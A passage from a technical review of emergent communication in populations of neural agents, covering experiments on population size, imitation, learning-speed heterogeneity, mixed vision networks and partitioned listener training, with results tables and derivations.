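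In the two-camp game, central control means that gradients pass from the listener back to the speaker during training. These gradients specify how to change each part of the message to suit that particular listener, while a reward measures only how well the message worked. This detail could make it easier for a speaker to signal differently to different partners. But gradients do not always lead to separate codes, since the senders that Mahaut and colleagues trained on continuous messages converged on very similar ones. Separate codes can also arise without gradients from the listener. The fixed speakers of Toquebiau and colleagues learned only from rewards, and their messages hardly agreed.

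Shared weights are another possible explanation. Kim and Oh's agents speak with one network and listen with another, while Toquebiau and colleagues' agents use the same two networks for both roles. Sharing probably helps, but it does not guarantee that an agent speaks the language it understands. Graesser and colleagues' paired agents shared much of their networks between the two roles and still failed to communicate with copies of themselves. Dubova and colleagues' agents used the same hidden layers for both roles, yet developed two vocabularies when arranged in a ring.

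Lian, Verhoef and Bisazza (2024), in *NeLLCom-X*, tested this more directly with agents that first learned a small artificial language and then talked to each other. Its sentences describe who does what to whom, with the subject before or after the object and an optional marker to identify the object. Each agent has separate networks for speaking and listening that share representations of words and meanings. The researchers paired agents that had learned opposite preferences for word order. Without self-play, the agents came to understand each other but could hardly understand themselves, and in many pairs the two agents settled on opposite word orders. One round of self-play after every ten rounds with a partner prevented this. Lian and colleagues conclude that self-play is necessary, but they tested removing it only in pairs, where nothing else forces an agent to speak as it listens.

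Larger groups had less redundant languages in a comparison of groups of 2, 4, 8 and 20 agents, all with self-play. A group with a consistent word order does not need the marker, and the correlation between flexible word order and use of the marker rose from 0.32 in pairs to 0.73 in groups of 20. Pairs did not catch up when they trained for longer. However, each data point is a group average, and averages over 20 agents contain less noise than averages over two. This could strengthen the correlation even if individual agents behaved the same way regardless of group size.

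The number of available messages also matters, because separate codes require more of them. Toquebiau and colleagues varied the number of symbols in the portrait game. With fixed speakers and listeners, conventionality was 80.5% with 10 symbols, 18.5% with 100 and 6.1% with 500. For agents that played both roles, it stayed above 81% at every vocabulary size from 35 to 500, and 31 to 35 symbols made up nearly all of their messages. A smaller vocabulary can therefore make fixed speakers agree, but 10 symbols were too few to distinguish the portraits well. Even agents that played both roles succeeded only 76.1% of the time with 10 symbols.

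The game of Dubova and colleagues has only four signals, so agents that use a different signal for each action cannot have separate vocabularies. Two such agents can differ only by giving the same signals different meanings, which would confuse any partner they share. One version of the two-camp game uses ten continuous numbers instead, which allow many more codes that a listener could tell apart.

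A shared code is also not necessarily compositional. In the foraging game, when agents trained only with others, topographic similarity rose with group size and levelled off at about six agents. When they also trained with copies of themselves, it generally rose until groups had 12 to 15 members, but the highest score came from a group of two. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues warn that agents in such a small group may have overfitted to their fixed partner, so their language might not work well with anyone else.

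## Up to fifty pairs describing natural images

Besides a shared language, researchers hope larger populations will produce codes that work on new objects and that outsiders can learn. In 2022, Chaabouni and colleagues looked for these benefits with up to 50 speakers and 50 listeners, which exchanged strings of symbols about photographs. To justify using populations, they cited the "extreme co-adaptation and overfitting" of single pairs and the laboratory study in which larger groups of people built more systematic languages. But adding agents did little by itself, and populations improved consistently only when the researchers changed how the agents interacted.

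### Making the game hard enough

The agents played the discrimination game with two collections of photographs, ImageNet (about 1.3 million training images) and CelebA (about 169,000). A frozen network first turned each image into 2,048 numbers. The speaker described its image with ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, and the listener had to find the image among 1,024 candidates.

Earlier games rarely had more than a dozen distractors, which is too few to tell a good code from a mediocre one. Chaabouni and colleagues trained single pairs on ImageNet with 64, 256 or 1,024 candidates. When tested with 16 candidates, all the pairs scored above 99.7%. When tested with 1,024, they scored 87.36%, 93.25% and 96.09% respectively. An experiment that compared populations using only 16 candidates would have found little difference between them.

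The hard game also made training unstable. With 20 candidates, single pairs reached 98.9% on the training images, but with 1,024 they averaged only 76.0%, and some runs did far worse than others. The researchers fixed this by penalising speakers for changing too quickly. Alongside the speaker's weights θ, the program keeps a slow average θ̄, which it updates at every step:

θ̄ ← 0.99 θ̄ + 0.01 θ.

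The speaker's loss then includes half the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current speaker's symbol probabilities and the averaged speaker's. With this penalty, pairs reached 98.3% in the hard game. The researchers also used the penalty in all the population experiments.

### Why they set topographic similarity aside

Pairs that trained with more candidates generalised better, so a useful measure of their codes should have risen as well. Topographic similarity did not. The results for single pairs on CelebA were:

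| Candidates in training | Accuracy on new images | Topographic similarity, from images | Topographic similarity, from labels | New listener, 4,096 candidates | New listener, naming the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 74.5% | 0.319 | 0.142 | 56.3% | 15.5% |
| 64 | 80.2% | 0.287 | 0.122 | 66.5% | 23.1% |
| 256 | 85.0% | 0.307 | 0.123 | 76.6% | 33.7% |
| 1,024 | 89.0% | 0.302 | 0.135 | 83.6% | 44.0% |

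The correlation between topographic similarity and accuracy on new images was 0.08 on CelebA and 0.09 on ImageNet, and neither was statistically significant. CelebA comes with 40 yes-or-no labels for each portrait, such as whether the person wears glasses. Measuring the distance between portraits with these labels did not produce a significant correlation either.

Chaabouni and colleagues suggest several reasons. The agents may describe features that nobody labelled, such as the shape of a forehead or the angle of a smile. The chosen distances may not suit photographs, and speakers may use synonyms, which lower the score. A later result from Toquebiau and colleagues fits the first explanation. They compared their agents' symbols with the same labels and found that symbols stood for bundles of features. One symbol tended to go with smiling, young and blond-haired people, and another with older,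 grey-haired men. A code like this can be perfectly regular even if no part of it stands for hair colour alone.

Instead of topographic similarity, Chaabouni and colleagues used their version of the ease-of-teaching test, in which new listeners learn a different task from a frozen speaker's messages. They tested up to five speakers from each run, with three new listeners per speaker and 10,000 training steps. The tasks included classifying the image, rebuilding it and picking it from a larger set of candidates. On CelebA, scores on every version of this transfer test correlated above 0.90 with accuracy on new images. The blurry faces that listeners rebuilt gave some idea of what the messages contained. They usually had the right hair colour and gender but did not reflect age, skin tone or the direction the person was facing.

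The high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from pairs that trained on games of very different difficulty. A harder game forces the speaker to include more detail, which helps both the original listener and a new one. Comparing population sizes requires ranking codes from equally hard games, and it is less clear whether the test can do that. The researchers also note that the test measures how much information the messages contain, not whether they are compositional. They gave no compositionality score for the populations, so the experiment does not directly test whether neural populations repeat the human result, which concerned the structure of the language.

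### Ten or fifty pairs against the best of ten

The researchers trained populations of 1, 10 and 50 pairs, with ten random seeds for each. Each agent trained about once per step, whatever the population size. To score a population, they took up to ten speakers and ten listeners and averaged the accuracy over all their pairings. For 50 pairs, this covered 100 of the 2,500 possible pairings.

A larger population takes longer to train if every agent gets the same amount of practice. On one type of graphics processor, training on ImageNet took 10.5 hours for one pair, 95 hours for 10 pairs and 472 hours for 50. The increase was smaller on CelebA, from 7.4 hours to 38 and 187. Anyone with enough computing time for a population of 10 pairs could instead train about ten pairs separately and keep the best one. Chaabouni and colleagues therefore compared populations with both the average single pair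 and the one with the highest validation accuracy out of ten.

Comparing against the best of ten separate pairs is about right for a population of 10 pairs but favors a population of 50, since the best of 50 separate pairs would probably score higher. The comparison also puts populations at a disadvantage, because it uses the best single pair but averages a population's score over its members. Someone who had trained a population could also keep only its best speaker and listener.

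The results were:

| Setting | CelebA, accuracy | CelebA, drop from noise | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, drop from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average single pair | 89.00% | 37.90% | 96.09% | 18.90% |
| Best single pair | 90.73% | 35.82% | 97.55% | 27.83% |
| 10 pairs | 91.06% | 37.56% | 95.78% | 14.58% |
| 50 pairs | 90.69% | 38.87% | 95.29% | 15.21% |

On CelebA, 10 pairs scored about two points higher than the average single pair. Chance variation between runs wouldn't easily explain this difference, since the standard errors were 0.48 for one pair and 0.23 for ten. But 10 pairs barely did better than the best single pair, and 50 pairs did no better than 10. On ImageNet, accuracy fell slightly as the population grew, and the best single pair clearly beat both populations.

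Populations may have helped only on CelebA because it has far fewer training images than ImageNet. The researchers saw some overfitting on CelebA by the end of training, and in the single-pair experiments with photographs, holding the listener back also helped most when data was scarce. They tested each run at the checkpoint with the lowest listener loss on validation images. This is a form of early stopping, so it may have removed some of the overfitting that a population was supposed to prevent.

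For the noise test, the researchers added random noise to the images, with different noise for the speaker and the listener, and measured the drop in accuracy. On ImageNet, populations lost less accuracy than the average single pair, but 50 pairs again had no advantage over 10. The best single pair lost the most, and Chaabouni and colleagues think this is because its code was too specialised for the original game.

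Pairs with similarly high accuracy can develop very different codes. Single pairs trained on ImageNet averaged 95.96% accuracy on ImageNet images, but 36.73% on CelebA portraits without further training. Two pairs whose ImageNet scores differed by 0.23 points scored 27.88% and 68.49% on CelebA. The "best" pair is therefore a strong baseline when the test resembles the training game, but choosing it by accuracy does not reliably find the code that works best elsewhere.

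The results of the transfer tests were also mixed. On CelebA, new listeners learned more from populations than from single pairs, but in the discrimination task they did better with speakers from 10 pairs than with speakers from 50. On ImageNet, populations had no consistent advantage. Galke and Raviv contrast these results with the earlier communities of autoencoders, which benefited from more members but sent numbers instead of symbols.

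The training and test sets contained different portraits of the same people. In a further experiment, Chaabouni and colleagues used CelebA's official split, which puts different people in each set. Accuracy was 90.08% for the average single pair, 90.42% for 10 pairs and 90.91% for 50, compared with 92.60% for the best single pair. Testing on unfamiliar people therefore did not reveal an advantage of larger populations that the first test had missed.

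### Copying the best speaker and taking a vote

Chaabouni and colleagues suspected that ordinary population training wastes the variety among agents, because it treats them all alike. They added a way for speakers to learn from each other, which works as follows:

1. Random pairs play the game for a fixed number of steps. After each batch, the program updates a running average of each speaker's accuracy, giving 99% of the weight to the old average and 1% to the new result.
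2. The program draws a random group of speakers and makes the one with the highest average the teacher.
3. The teacher describes a batch of images. The program trains the other speakers in the group to produce the same symbols for those images.
4. The agents go back to playing the game.

In an imitation step, a student's loss is the negative log of the probability it gives to the teacher's message, so a speaker learns from right answers, much as a listener does. For 50 pairs, the best schedule on both datasets was one imitation step after every ten ordinary steps.

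The other addition, voting, applies only after training. Up to ten listeners receive the same message, and the program averages the probabilities they give to each candidate and chooses the candidate with the highest average. Suppose three listeners give the right image probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, and give one of the wrong images 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. The first listener alone would choose the wrong image, but the vote selects the right one because its average is 0.50 and the wrong one's is 0.27.

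| Setting | CelebA, accuracy | CelebA, drop from noise | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, drop from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pairs, imitation | 91.84% | 35.47% | 96.79% | 13.46% |
| 10 pairs, imitation and voting | 92.19% | 35.21% | 96.95% | 13.27% |
| 50 pairs, imitation | 92.82% | 32.69% | 96.70% | 12.92% |
| 50 pairs, imitation and voting | 93.13% | 32.40% | 96.85% | 12.75% |

Imitation improved every score in the table, and voting added a little more. With both, 50 pairs beat the best single pair by 2.4 points on CelebA. On ImageNet, they were still 0.7 points behind the best single pair, but noise reduced their accuracy less than half as much as it reduced the single pair's.

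Imitation also made it easier for new listeners to pick out images on both datasets. But when new listeners had to name the person in a CelebA portrait, populations without imitation did better.

### How much credit the population deserves

We can learn little about the language from voting, because voting doesn't change the speaker's messages. Combining several networks usually reduces errors, and one could train ten listeners on a single frozen speaker's messages and let them vote in the same way.

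Imitation depends more clearly on having a group, because a speaker needs others in order to copy the best of them. There is also some evidence that larger groups do better when speakers imitate each other. On portraits of unfamiliar people, accuracy rose from 92.01% (standard error 0.40) with 10 pairs to 93.41% (standard error 0.19) with 50. Without imitation, the difference between 10 and 50 pairs was much smaller. A larger group may help because it is more likely to contain a good speaker for the others to copy. On ImageNet, though, 50 pairs with imitation did no better than 10.

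The experiment cannot separate the effect of copying from the effect of changing partners, because it has no group in which speakers copied the best speaker but kept their own listeners. The runs with imitation also benefited from extra tuning, since the researchers tried different group sizes and schedules and kept the combination with the highest validation accuracy. The comparison with the best single pair leaves out the computing time for this search.

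A single pair could achieve much of the same gain on CelebA. When Chaabouni and colleagues reset its listener to random weights every 51,000 steps, average accuracy rose from 89.00% to 92.21%, and the drop in accuracy from noise fell from 37.90% to 18.34%. The reset pair was nearly as accurate as 50 pairs with imitation and far more resistant to noise, without the need to train 100 networks. Accuracy on new portraits is therefore weak evidence that a population is necessary.

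Michel and colleagues also treat imitation as an addition to population training, not as an effect of the population itself. They argue that once listeners have fully adapted, ordinary training gives speakers essentially the same objective at any population size.

Copying only the most successful speaker may also avoid the drop in success that imitation caused in Toquebiau and colleagues' experiments, where agents copied failed messages too. But Chaabouni and colleagues did not measure how similar the speakers' messages became, so it is unclear whether the gain came from speakers sharing a code or from each speaker learning a better one.

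### Adding speakers who see different things

A more recent experiment found that adding agents had a striking effect, but the agents were not interchangeable partners. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (Kaszyński, 2026) used simulated videos of a ball sliding down a ramp and bouncing on the ground. The balls vary in friction, which affects how fast they slide, and in elasticity, which affects how high they bounce. A listener receives messages about two balls and must decide which has more friction and which is more elastic.

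In the version with two speakers, each watches the video of one ball and sends two symbols, each with five possible values. In the version with four, the speakers split each video's eight frames, so each sees only two frames and sends two symbols about them. The listener reads all eight symbols together.

Kaszyński measured compositionality by whether each position in a message was about only one property. For each position, the score is

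(I₁ − I₂) / I₁,

where I₁ is the information that the symbol gives about the property it reveals most about, and I₂ is the information it gives about the other. If a symbol gives 1 unit of information about friction and 0.2 about elasticity, it scores 0.8. Kaszyński counted a run as compositional if the average over all positions was above 0.4:

| Speakers | Symbols about each ball | Compositional runs | Accuracy on new combinations |
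|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 2 | 43 of 80 (54%) | 76.7% |
| Two, with longer messages | 4 | 7 of 20 (35%) | 87.1% |
| Three | 6 | 20 of 20 (100%) | 98.1% |
| Four | 8 | 80 of 80 (100%) | 98.3% |

Kaszyński attributes the effect to having several speakers who each compress part of the evidence separately. All 20 runs were still compositional when the four speakers received random frames, so the effect does not depend on one speaker seeing the slide and another the bounce. Kaszyński also rules out message length, because longer messages from two speakers did not make compositional runs more common. This result makes length alone a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, since the longer messages had four symbols per ball and the four speakers sent eight.

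In the populations of Chaabouni and colleagues, every speaker sees the whole image and sends a complete description, so a listener needs only one speaker at a time. Kaszyński's four speakers each supply part of the description, so the listener needs all four to get the whole. Every main run trained the speakers with three listeners, all of which restarted from random weights every 40 passes through the data. When two speakers trained without these restarts, only 20% of runs were compositional. The jump from 54% to 100% therefore shows what can happen when a description is split among more speakers, rather than when each speaker has more partners.

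Kaszyński found a similar pattern with real videos of falling objects, where the listener had to compare mass and bounciness. The messages were compositional in three of ten runs with two speakers and nine of ten with four. But the listener got both comparisons right 55.0% of the time with two speakers and 52.8% with four, so the more compositional messages did not make it more accurate.

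## Populations whose members learn at different speeds

The four speakers who watched the bouncing balls saw different frames but all learned in the same way, as agents in the same role do in most population experiments. Rita and colleagues suspected that this uniformity explains why larger populations of networks had not developed better codes. In their 2022 study of population heterogeneity, population size began to affect the codes once agents learned at different speeds. The strongest influence was how fast speakers learned compared with listeners, which an experimenter can change without adding agents.

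### Identical agents

The researchers began with populations of up to 20 identical pairs in the reconstruction game with four attributes. They trained each population six times, with different seeds, until its losses stopped changing, so too little training should not explain poor results in the larger populations.

None of the scores improved with population size. The rank correlation with the number of pairs was −0.44 for language similarity, −0.52 for message consistency (the reverse of entropy), −0.15 for topographic similarity and −0.14 for generalisation. The paper's appendix marks only the first two as statistically significant. Language similarity nevertheless stayed almost constant, since a rank correlation measures how steadily a score moves in one direction, not how far. The scores also varied as much between runs in large populations as in small ones. A second game, with two attributes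 of ten values each, gave the same pattern.

The paper's generalisation scores seem to be the share of attributes that listeners got right, although the paper describes all-or-nothing scoring. It reports a score of 0.24 for untrained networks, which is about the chance of guessing a single attribute. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a guessing listener would succeed once in 256 tries.

### Fast speakers and slow listeners

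To study learning speed separately from population size, Rita and colleagues used two speakers and two listeners, the smallest population in which one can compare speakers' messages. After each game, the program updates each agent with probability p. An agent with p = 1 learns from every game, and an agent with p = 0.01 learns from about one in a hundred. The researchers could have changed the size of each update instead, but large updates can destroy what a network has already learned.

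They tried seven values of p between 0.01 and 1 for each role and compared the results by the speed ratio

ρ = p(speaker) / p(listener).

With p = 1 for speakers and 0.1 for listeners, ρ is 10, so a speaker gets ten updates for each listener update. Values of 0.2 and 0.02 give the same ratio. Changing both speeds together had little effect on the code, but changing the ratio had a large effect. When speakers were much faster, they used nearly the same messages as each other, hardly ever used synonyms, and had more compositional codes. When listeners were much faster, the codes were poor on all these measures.

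The researchers found a similar but weaker pattern when they varied the sizes of the networks instead. The table gives the rank correlations with each ratio of speaker to listener:

| Score | Speed ratio | Network size ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Language similarity | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| Message consistency | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Topographic similarity | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Generalisation | 0.34 | 0.09 |

Network size may matter partly because it affects how fast agents learn. When the researchers paired new listeners with a trained, frozen speaker, listeners with 512 hidden units reached 95% accuracy after about 50 batches, while those with 32 units needed about 250. New speakers paired with a frozen listener needed about 100 batches with 512 units and about 900 with 32.

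Unequal numbers of speakers and listeners also change the ratio of their learning speeds. If one speaker and one listener play at each step in a population of two speakers and 100 listeners, each speaker plays in half the games and each listener in one out of a hundred. A speaker then gets 50 times as many updates as a listener. In the two-attribute game, the researchers varied both numbers between 1 and 100, and language similarity ranged from very low to nearly perfect depending on the ratio. This may explain the null result with identical agents, because adding speakers and listeners in equal numbers leaves the ratio at 1 however large the population becomes.

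### Why the ratio matters

Suppose the listeners learn so fast that they fully adapt to the speakers' current codes before the speakers change. One speaker alternates between "aa" and "ba" for the red circle, and the other says "cd". The listeners learn all three messages, so every message earns the highest possible reward. The reward therefore doesn't push either speaker to drop a synonym, copy the other or use letters systematically. As in the single-pair analysis by Rita and colleagues, only the information loss remains, so even a nearly random code is good enough if its messages are unambiguous.

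Now suppose the listeners hardly change while the speakers learn. On hearing "aa", they give the red circle a probability of 0.4, and on hearing "ba", a probability of 0.3. If the reward is the logarithm of this probability, "aa" earns −0.92 and "ba" earns −1.20. A speaker with enough updates will always choose "aa", which makes its messages consistent. The other speaker gets the same rewards from the same listeners, so it will probably choose "aa" too, even without hearing the first speaker. When the listeners finally update, they learn to interpret "aa" better, which reinforces the speakers' choice.

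This argument explains consistency and agreement better than compositionality, since an irregular code could in principle suit a slow listener better. Rita and colleagues propose that fast speakers settle on codes that slow listeners can learn easily, which would favour compositional codes if those are as easy to teach as Li and Bowling found. They did not test this link directly, but it is consistent with the single-pair experiments, in which training the listener too much between speaker updates led to codes that generalised badly. Slowing the listener must also stop helping at some point, because if the listener never learned, the speakers could only adapt to its random weights.

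### Mixing speeds in larger populations

In the main experiment, each speaker and each listener got its own speed, which the program drew at random at the start of training and then kept fixed. The speeds came from a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve:

ln p ~ Normal(−1, 1).

The median speed is about 0.37, so half the agents learn from fewer than 37% of their games. About one draw in six is above 1, which presumably means that the agent learns from every game. The scores now changed as populations grew from 2 to 20 pairs:

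| Score | Correlation with size | From 2 to 20 pairs | Reduction in spread across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language similarity | 0.55 | From low to nearly the maximum | 10 times |
| Message consistency | 0.24 | From low to nearly the maximum | 15 times |
| Topographic similarity | 0.21 | 22% higher on average | 2 times |
| Generalisation | −0.04 | About the same | Smaller effect |

The correlations for the first three scores are statistically significant, though two of them are weak. The spread is the standard deviation across the six runs.

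Rita and colleagues suggest that larger populations do better because they are more likely to contain extreme agents, especially very slow listeners. A draw from this distribution has a 9.6% chance of falling below 0.1, so the chance that at least one listener is this slow is 18% among two listeners and 87% among twenty.

However, slow listeners make up about a tenth of all listeners on average, whatever the population's size, so a speaker does not meet them more often in a larger population. The explanation works only if a few slow listeners have a disproportionate influence on the speakers. That is plausible, because a listener that already understands every message rewards all messages equally. If nine listeners out of ten do so, only the slow one's rewards favor some messages over others.

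Two further runs give this explanation mixed support. When the researchers halved the standard deviation of ln p to 0.5, similarity and consistency rose more slowly with population size, and topographic similarity hardly rose at all. This fits the explanation, because twenty listeners in this version have only a 9% chance of including one with a speed below 0.1. The researchers then drew speeds from a beta distribution, Beta(1, 2), which has a similar variance but many more slow agents. The chance of at least one such listener then rises from 34% among two to nearly 99% among twenty. If slow listeners were enough, compositionality should have risen clearly with population size, but the paper describes the trends as similar to those of the narrow log-normal version. Very fast speakers, which are common only in the original distribution, may also matter.

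### Why larger populations vary less

The smaller spread is simpler to explain, because chance differences in learning speed mostly average out in a larger population. With two pairs, one run may have slow speakers and fast listeners, which gives a poor code, and the next may have the opposite, which gives a good one. The standard deviation of an average falls with the square root of the number of draws, so the standard deviation of the speakers' mean ln p is 0.71 with two speakers and 0.22 with twenty.

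The spread of language similarity and message consistency fell much more than this. One likely reason is that both scores came close to their maximum, which left little room to vary. Another is that language similarity is averaged over 190 pairs when there are twenty speakers, but comes from a single pair when there are two. The halved spread in topographic similarity is weak evidence of any change, because standard deviations from six runs can easily differ by a factor of two by chance.

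Large mixed populations did better than large populations of identical agents, so average learning speed alone cannot explain why the scores rose.

Rita and colleagues also compared populations of two and ten pairs while varying the standard deviation of ln p from 0 to 5. The larger population's advantage in language similarity, consistency and generalisation grew as the range of speeds widened. At the widest settings, similarity was nearly 200% higher with ten pairs than with two, and generalisation was 10% higher, which brought it close to 100%. These settings are extreme. With a standard deviation of 5, about 42% of agents learn from every game and nearly a quarter learn from fewer than one in a hundred. Two pairs drawn from such a distribution are often badly matched, so part of the gain comes from the poor results of the two-pair populations.

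### How much of the effect is due to size

Larger mixed populations came closer to the best two-pair populations from the speed-ratio experiment, but even the largest did not match them. Two fast-learning speakers and two slow-learning listeners could develop a better code than a mixed population of forty networks. Size may therefore help only because larger populations are more likely to include a useful difference in speed.

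A mixed population does have the practical advantage that nobody has to find the right ratio of learning speeds. The best two-pair result comes from a search over many combinations of speeds, and the best ratio depends on the networks. When the researchers gave speakers 64 hidden units and listeners 512, the scores followed the same pattern but peaked at different ratios. A large population with varied speeds may be a reasonable choice for someone who lacks the compute to repeat this search for every new game, although training many agents also takes a lot of compute.

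The 2024 handbook chapter by Rita and colleagues says that varied learning speeds "recover the relationship between population size and language structure" found in people. The original paper says only that the contradiction "partially vanishes", which fits the evidence better because generalisation did not improve in the main experiment. The results do resemble those of the laboratory study of Dutch speakers, where larger groups also had more systematic languages and varied less. But the researchers acknowledge that it is unclear what an update probability corresponds to in people.

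Fixed roles also make it harder to compare the networks with people. The networks did best when speakers learned fast and listeners learned slowly, but a person who learns slowly does so both as a speaker and as a listener. A human community with varied learners would therefore pair fast speakers with slow listeners and also slow speakers with fast listeners. We can't tell from the experiment which pairing would have more influence. Variety is also not necessary for a shared language when agents play both roles, since Toquebiau and colleagues found that identical agents developed one at every group size tested.

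### Agents with different vision networks

Real systems may differ in architecture and training data, which are larger differences than learning speed. Mahaut and colleagues call the mixed-speed result encouraging, but note that it comes from varying one setting in otherwise identical networks. In their own 2023 experiment, five of the seven vision networks had learned to label the same large photo collection, one had learned from a different collection, and one had learned without labels.

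The researchers compared pairs with the same vision network, pairs with different ones, and a population in which all seven kinds served as both senders and receivers. With messages of 64 numbers, the percentages of correct choices were:

| Training | Familiar kinds of object | New kinds of object | Objects of one kind | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with the same network | 98.6 | 94.8 | 47.4 | 98.1 |
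| Pairs with different networks | 99.2 | 82.2 | 48.6 | 48.1 |
| Mixed population | 98.2 | 72.2 | 36.5 | 38.3 |

In the test with objects of one kind, a receiver might have to pick one magpie out of 32. The other tests had 64 candidates.

Mixing the networks did not make it harder to communicate about familiar objects, but it usually made the code less useful for unfamiliar images. Pairs with the same network can rely on fine visual details that both agents represent alike, and Mahaut and colleagues suspect that mixed agents are less likely to settle on such details. The population did worse than the mixed pairs on all three of the table's tests with unfamiliar images. With messages of only 16 numbers, however, it did better than the mixed pairs on new kinds of object (72.2% against 62.9%). The experiment had no population of identical networks and did not compare populations of different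 sizes, so it cannot show whether a larger community benefits from being mixed.

Each agent in the mixed population also needed less training data than an agent in a pair, and the population's code was easier for some newcomers to learn. To test this, the researchers froze the trained agents and added one with a vision network that the others did not have. With 16 numbers per message, new senders reached 88% accuracy on average when they learned from a pair and 95% from a population with six kinds of network. However, newcomers did not learn noticeably faster from populations.

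More recent work on agents that perceive differently has mostly used pairs. In *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026) trained two agents to caption photographs with five arbitrary symbols, without a common reward. The listener compared the speaker's caption with its own, tended to accept whichever better fitted its own view of the image, and trained on it. When both agents had the same vision network, one agent's caption picked out the right image for the other from ten candidates 75.5% of the time. This fell to 62.0% with moderately different networks and 35.5% with very different ones. The captions also came to reflect one agent's way of seeing more than the other's. These results come from only three seeds for each pairing. Mahaut and colleagues found no significant link between the similarity of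 two vision networks and success, perhaps because their agents trained towards a common goal and exchanged richer messages.

Pitzer and Mihai (2026), in *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities*, paired a speaker that heard sounds with a listener that saw images. When they connected this speaker to a listener from a sound-only pair, accuracy was 9.2%, no better than guessing. Further training improved the speaker's accuracy with the new listener but reduced it with the original one, even though neither listener was especially hard to communicate with on its own. After 15 more passes through the training data, accuracy reached 75.4% with the new listener and fell from 82.5% to 77.7% with the original. After 100 passes, it was 84.2% with the new listener and 71.2% with the original.

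That cost may grow with the size of the group. *Communication Heterogeneity and Collective Consensus in Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) studied rings of 20 to 120 simple units that had to reach agreement by exchanging signals. Rings with mixed signalling systems took longer to agree than rings with a single system, and the gap widened as the rings grew. However, information has further to travel in a larger ring, but not in a larger population where any speaker can meet any listener.

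## Training each listener with only its own speaker

Slow listeners seem to improve a population's codes because they cannot fully adapt to every speaker. Michel and colleagues found in 2023 that when listeners do fully adapt, a population of any size has the same training objective as a single pair, so there is little reason to expect that adding agents will change the language. They then changed the training so that each listener learned from only one speaker. This made agents much better at understanding partners they had never trained with, and larger populations developed more compositional codes.

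### What a shared listener learns

Suppose that N speakers and N listeners all play with each other, and that speaker i sends message m for object x with probability πᵢ(m | x). A listener does not know who is speaking. From its side, the N speakers look the same as one speaker that picks one of the N codes at random each time. This combined speaker sends m for x with the average probability

π̄(m | x) = [π₁(m | x) + … + π_N(m | x)] / N.

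As in the single-pair analysis, the best possible listener follows Bayes' rule, now applied to the combined speaker. If p(x) is the frequency of object x, it uses the posterior

π̄(x | m) = p(x) π̄(m | x) / Σ p(x′) π̄(m | x′).

To see why no listener can do better, take a single message m. The objects behind it have the probabilities π̄(x | m), and the listener gives them the probabilities ρ(x | m). The listener's average loss on this message is the cross-entropy of the two distributions, which splits into two parts:

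−Σ π̄(x | m) log ρ(x | m) = H(π̄(· | m)) + KL(π̄(· | m) ‖ ρ(· | m)).

The listener cannot change the first part, which is the entropy of the posterior. By Gibbs' inequality, the second part is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The loss is therefore lowest when ρ(x | m) equals π̄(x | m) for every message m.

At this step, Michel and colleagues write that the cross-entropy is zero when the distributions are equal, but this is true only of its second part. The cross-entropy as a whole falls to the entropy of the posterior, which is zero only if the message stands for a single object. The error does not affect the result, because the listener still does best by matching the posterior.

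If every listener meets every speaker, all the listeners face the same combined speaker and converge on the same posterior. In these experiments, a speaker's reward is the log-probability that the listener gives to the true object. With fully adapted listeners, the average reward across the population is therefore

E[log π̄(x | m)] = −H(X | M),

where H(X | M) is the information loss of the combined speaker, or how uncertain its messages leave the best possible listener. The formula is the same for every N. One speaker that switched at random among all the population's codes would earn exactly the same average reward with one listener, so the population has no goal that a single pair lacks.

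Michel and colleagues first prove this for a listener that chooses among all possible objects. In a game with fewer candidates, the best listener rescales the same posterior to cover only the candidates it sees, and the argument still holds. They suggest that this result explains why Rita and colleagues and Chaabouni and colleagues gained so little from adding identical agents.

### Different codes and clashing codes

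The simplest case has two equally common objects, A and B, and two speakers who share a listener. Speaker 1 sends message 1 for A and message 2 for B. Speaker 2 could use one of three codes:

| Speaker 2's messages | What the listener concludes from message 1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for A, 2 for B | Certainly A | 0 |
| 3 for A, 4 for B | Certainly A | 0 |
| 2 for A, 1 for B | A or B, with probability ½ each | −0.69 |

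If speaker 2 uses messages 3 and 4, the combined speaker sends message 1 for A half the time and never for B, so the posterior for A given message 1 is 1. Each of the other three messages also identifies its object with certainty. The listener has to learn four messages instead of two, but every exchange then gets the highest possible reward, log 1 = 0, so speaker 2 would gain nothing by switching to speaker 1's code.

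In the last row, the speakers use the same messages with opposite meanings. Each message stands for A half the time and B half the time, so the listener can only guess, and the average reward is log ½, or −0.69. Standard training, in which listeners learn from every speaker, therefore penalises speakers for giving the same message different meanings, but not for using different messages for the same meaning.

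Clashes are easy to avoid when there are many possible messages. Michel and colleagues use messages of up to ten symbols, drawn from a set of 20, which is enough for every speaker to have a separate code for every object. These separate codes serve the same purpose as the signatures that encoders added to their numbers in the earlier autoencoder experiments.

Populations with fixed roles can communicate successfully even when their speakers use different symbols for the same thing. In a colour game by Toquebiau and colleagues, five permanent speakers and five permanent listeners succeeded 97.4% of the time, but two speakers chose the same symbol for the same scene only 5.8% of the time. About 30 symbols made up 95% of their messages, compared with about nine in a population of agents who both spoke and listened.

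### One teacher for each listener

People in laboratory studies of group size both speak and listen, and Michel and colleagues suspected that this was the missing ingredient. They treated speaker i and listener i as two halves of one agent. In partitioned training, listener i learns only from speaker i, but speaker i still earns rewards from every listener it meets. One training step works as follows:

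```
draw speaker i and listener j from the pairs that may meet
speaker i sends one message per object
listener j answers, and speaker i learns from the reward
listener i answers the same messages and learns from its errors
```

Listener j changes only if it is speaker i's own listener. Listener i also answers, so each listener learns whenever its speaker plays. If listeners learned only when paired with their own speakers, a listener in a fully connected population would get an update in only one of every N games its speaker played. The extra calculation adds about 5% to the training time.

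Since listener j learns only from speaker j, it converges on speaker j's posterior, πⱼ(x | m), which is how likely x would be if speaker j had sent m. Up to a constant factor, the goal of speaker i is therefore

E[log πᵢ(x | m)] + Σ E[log πⱼ(x | m)],

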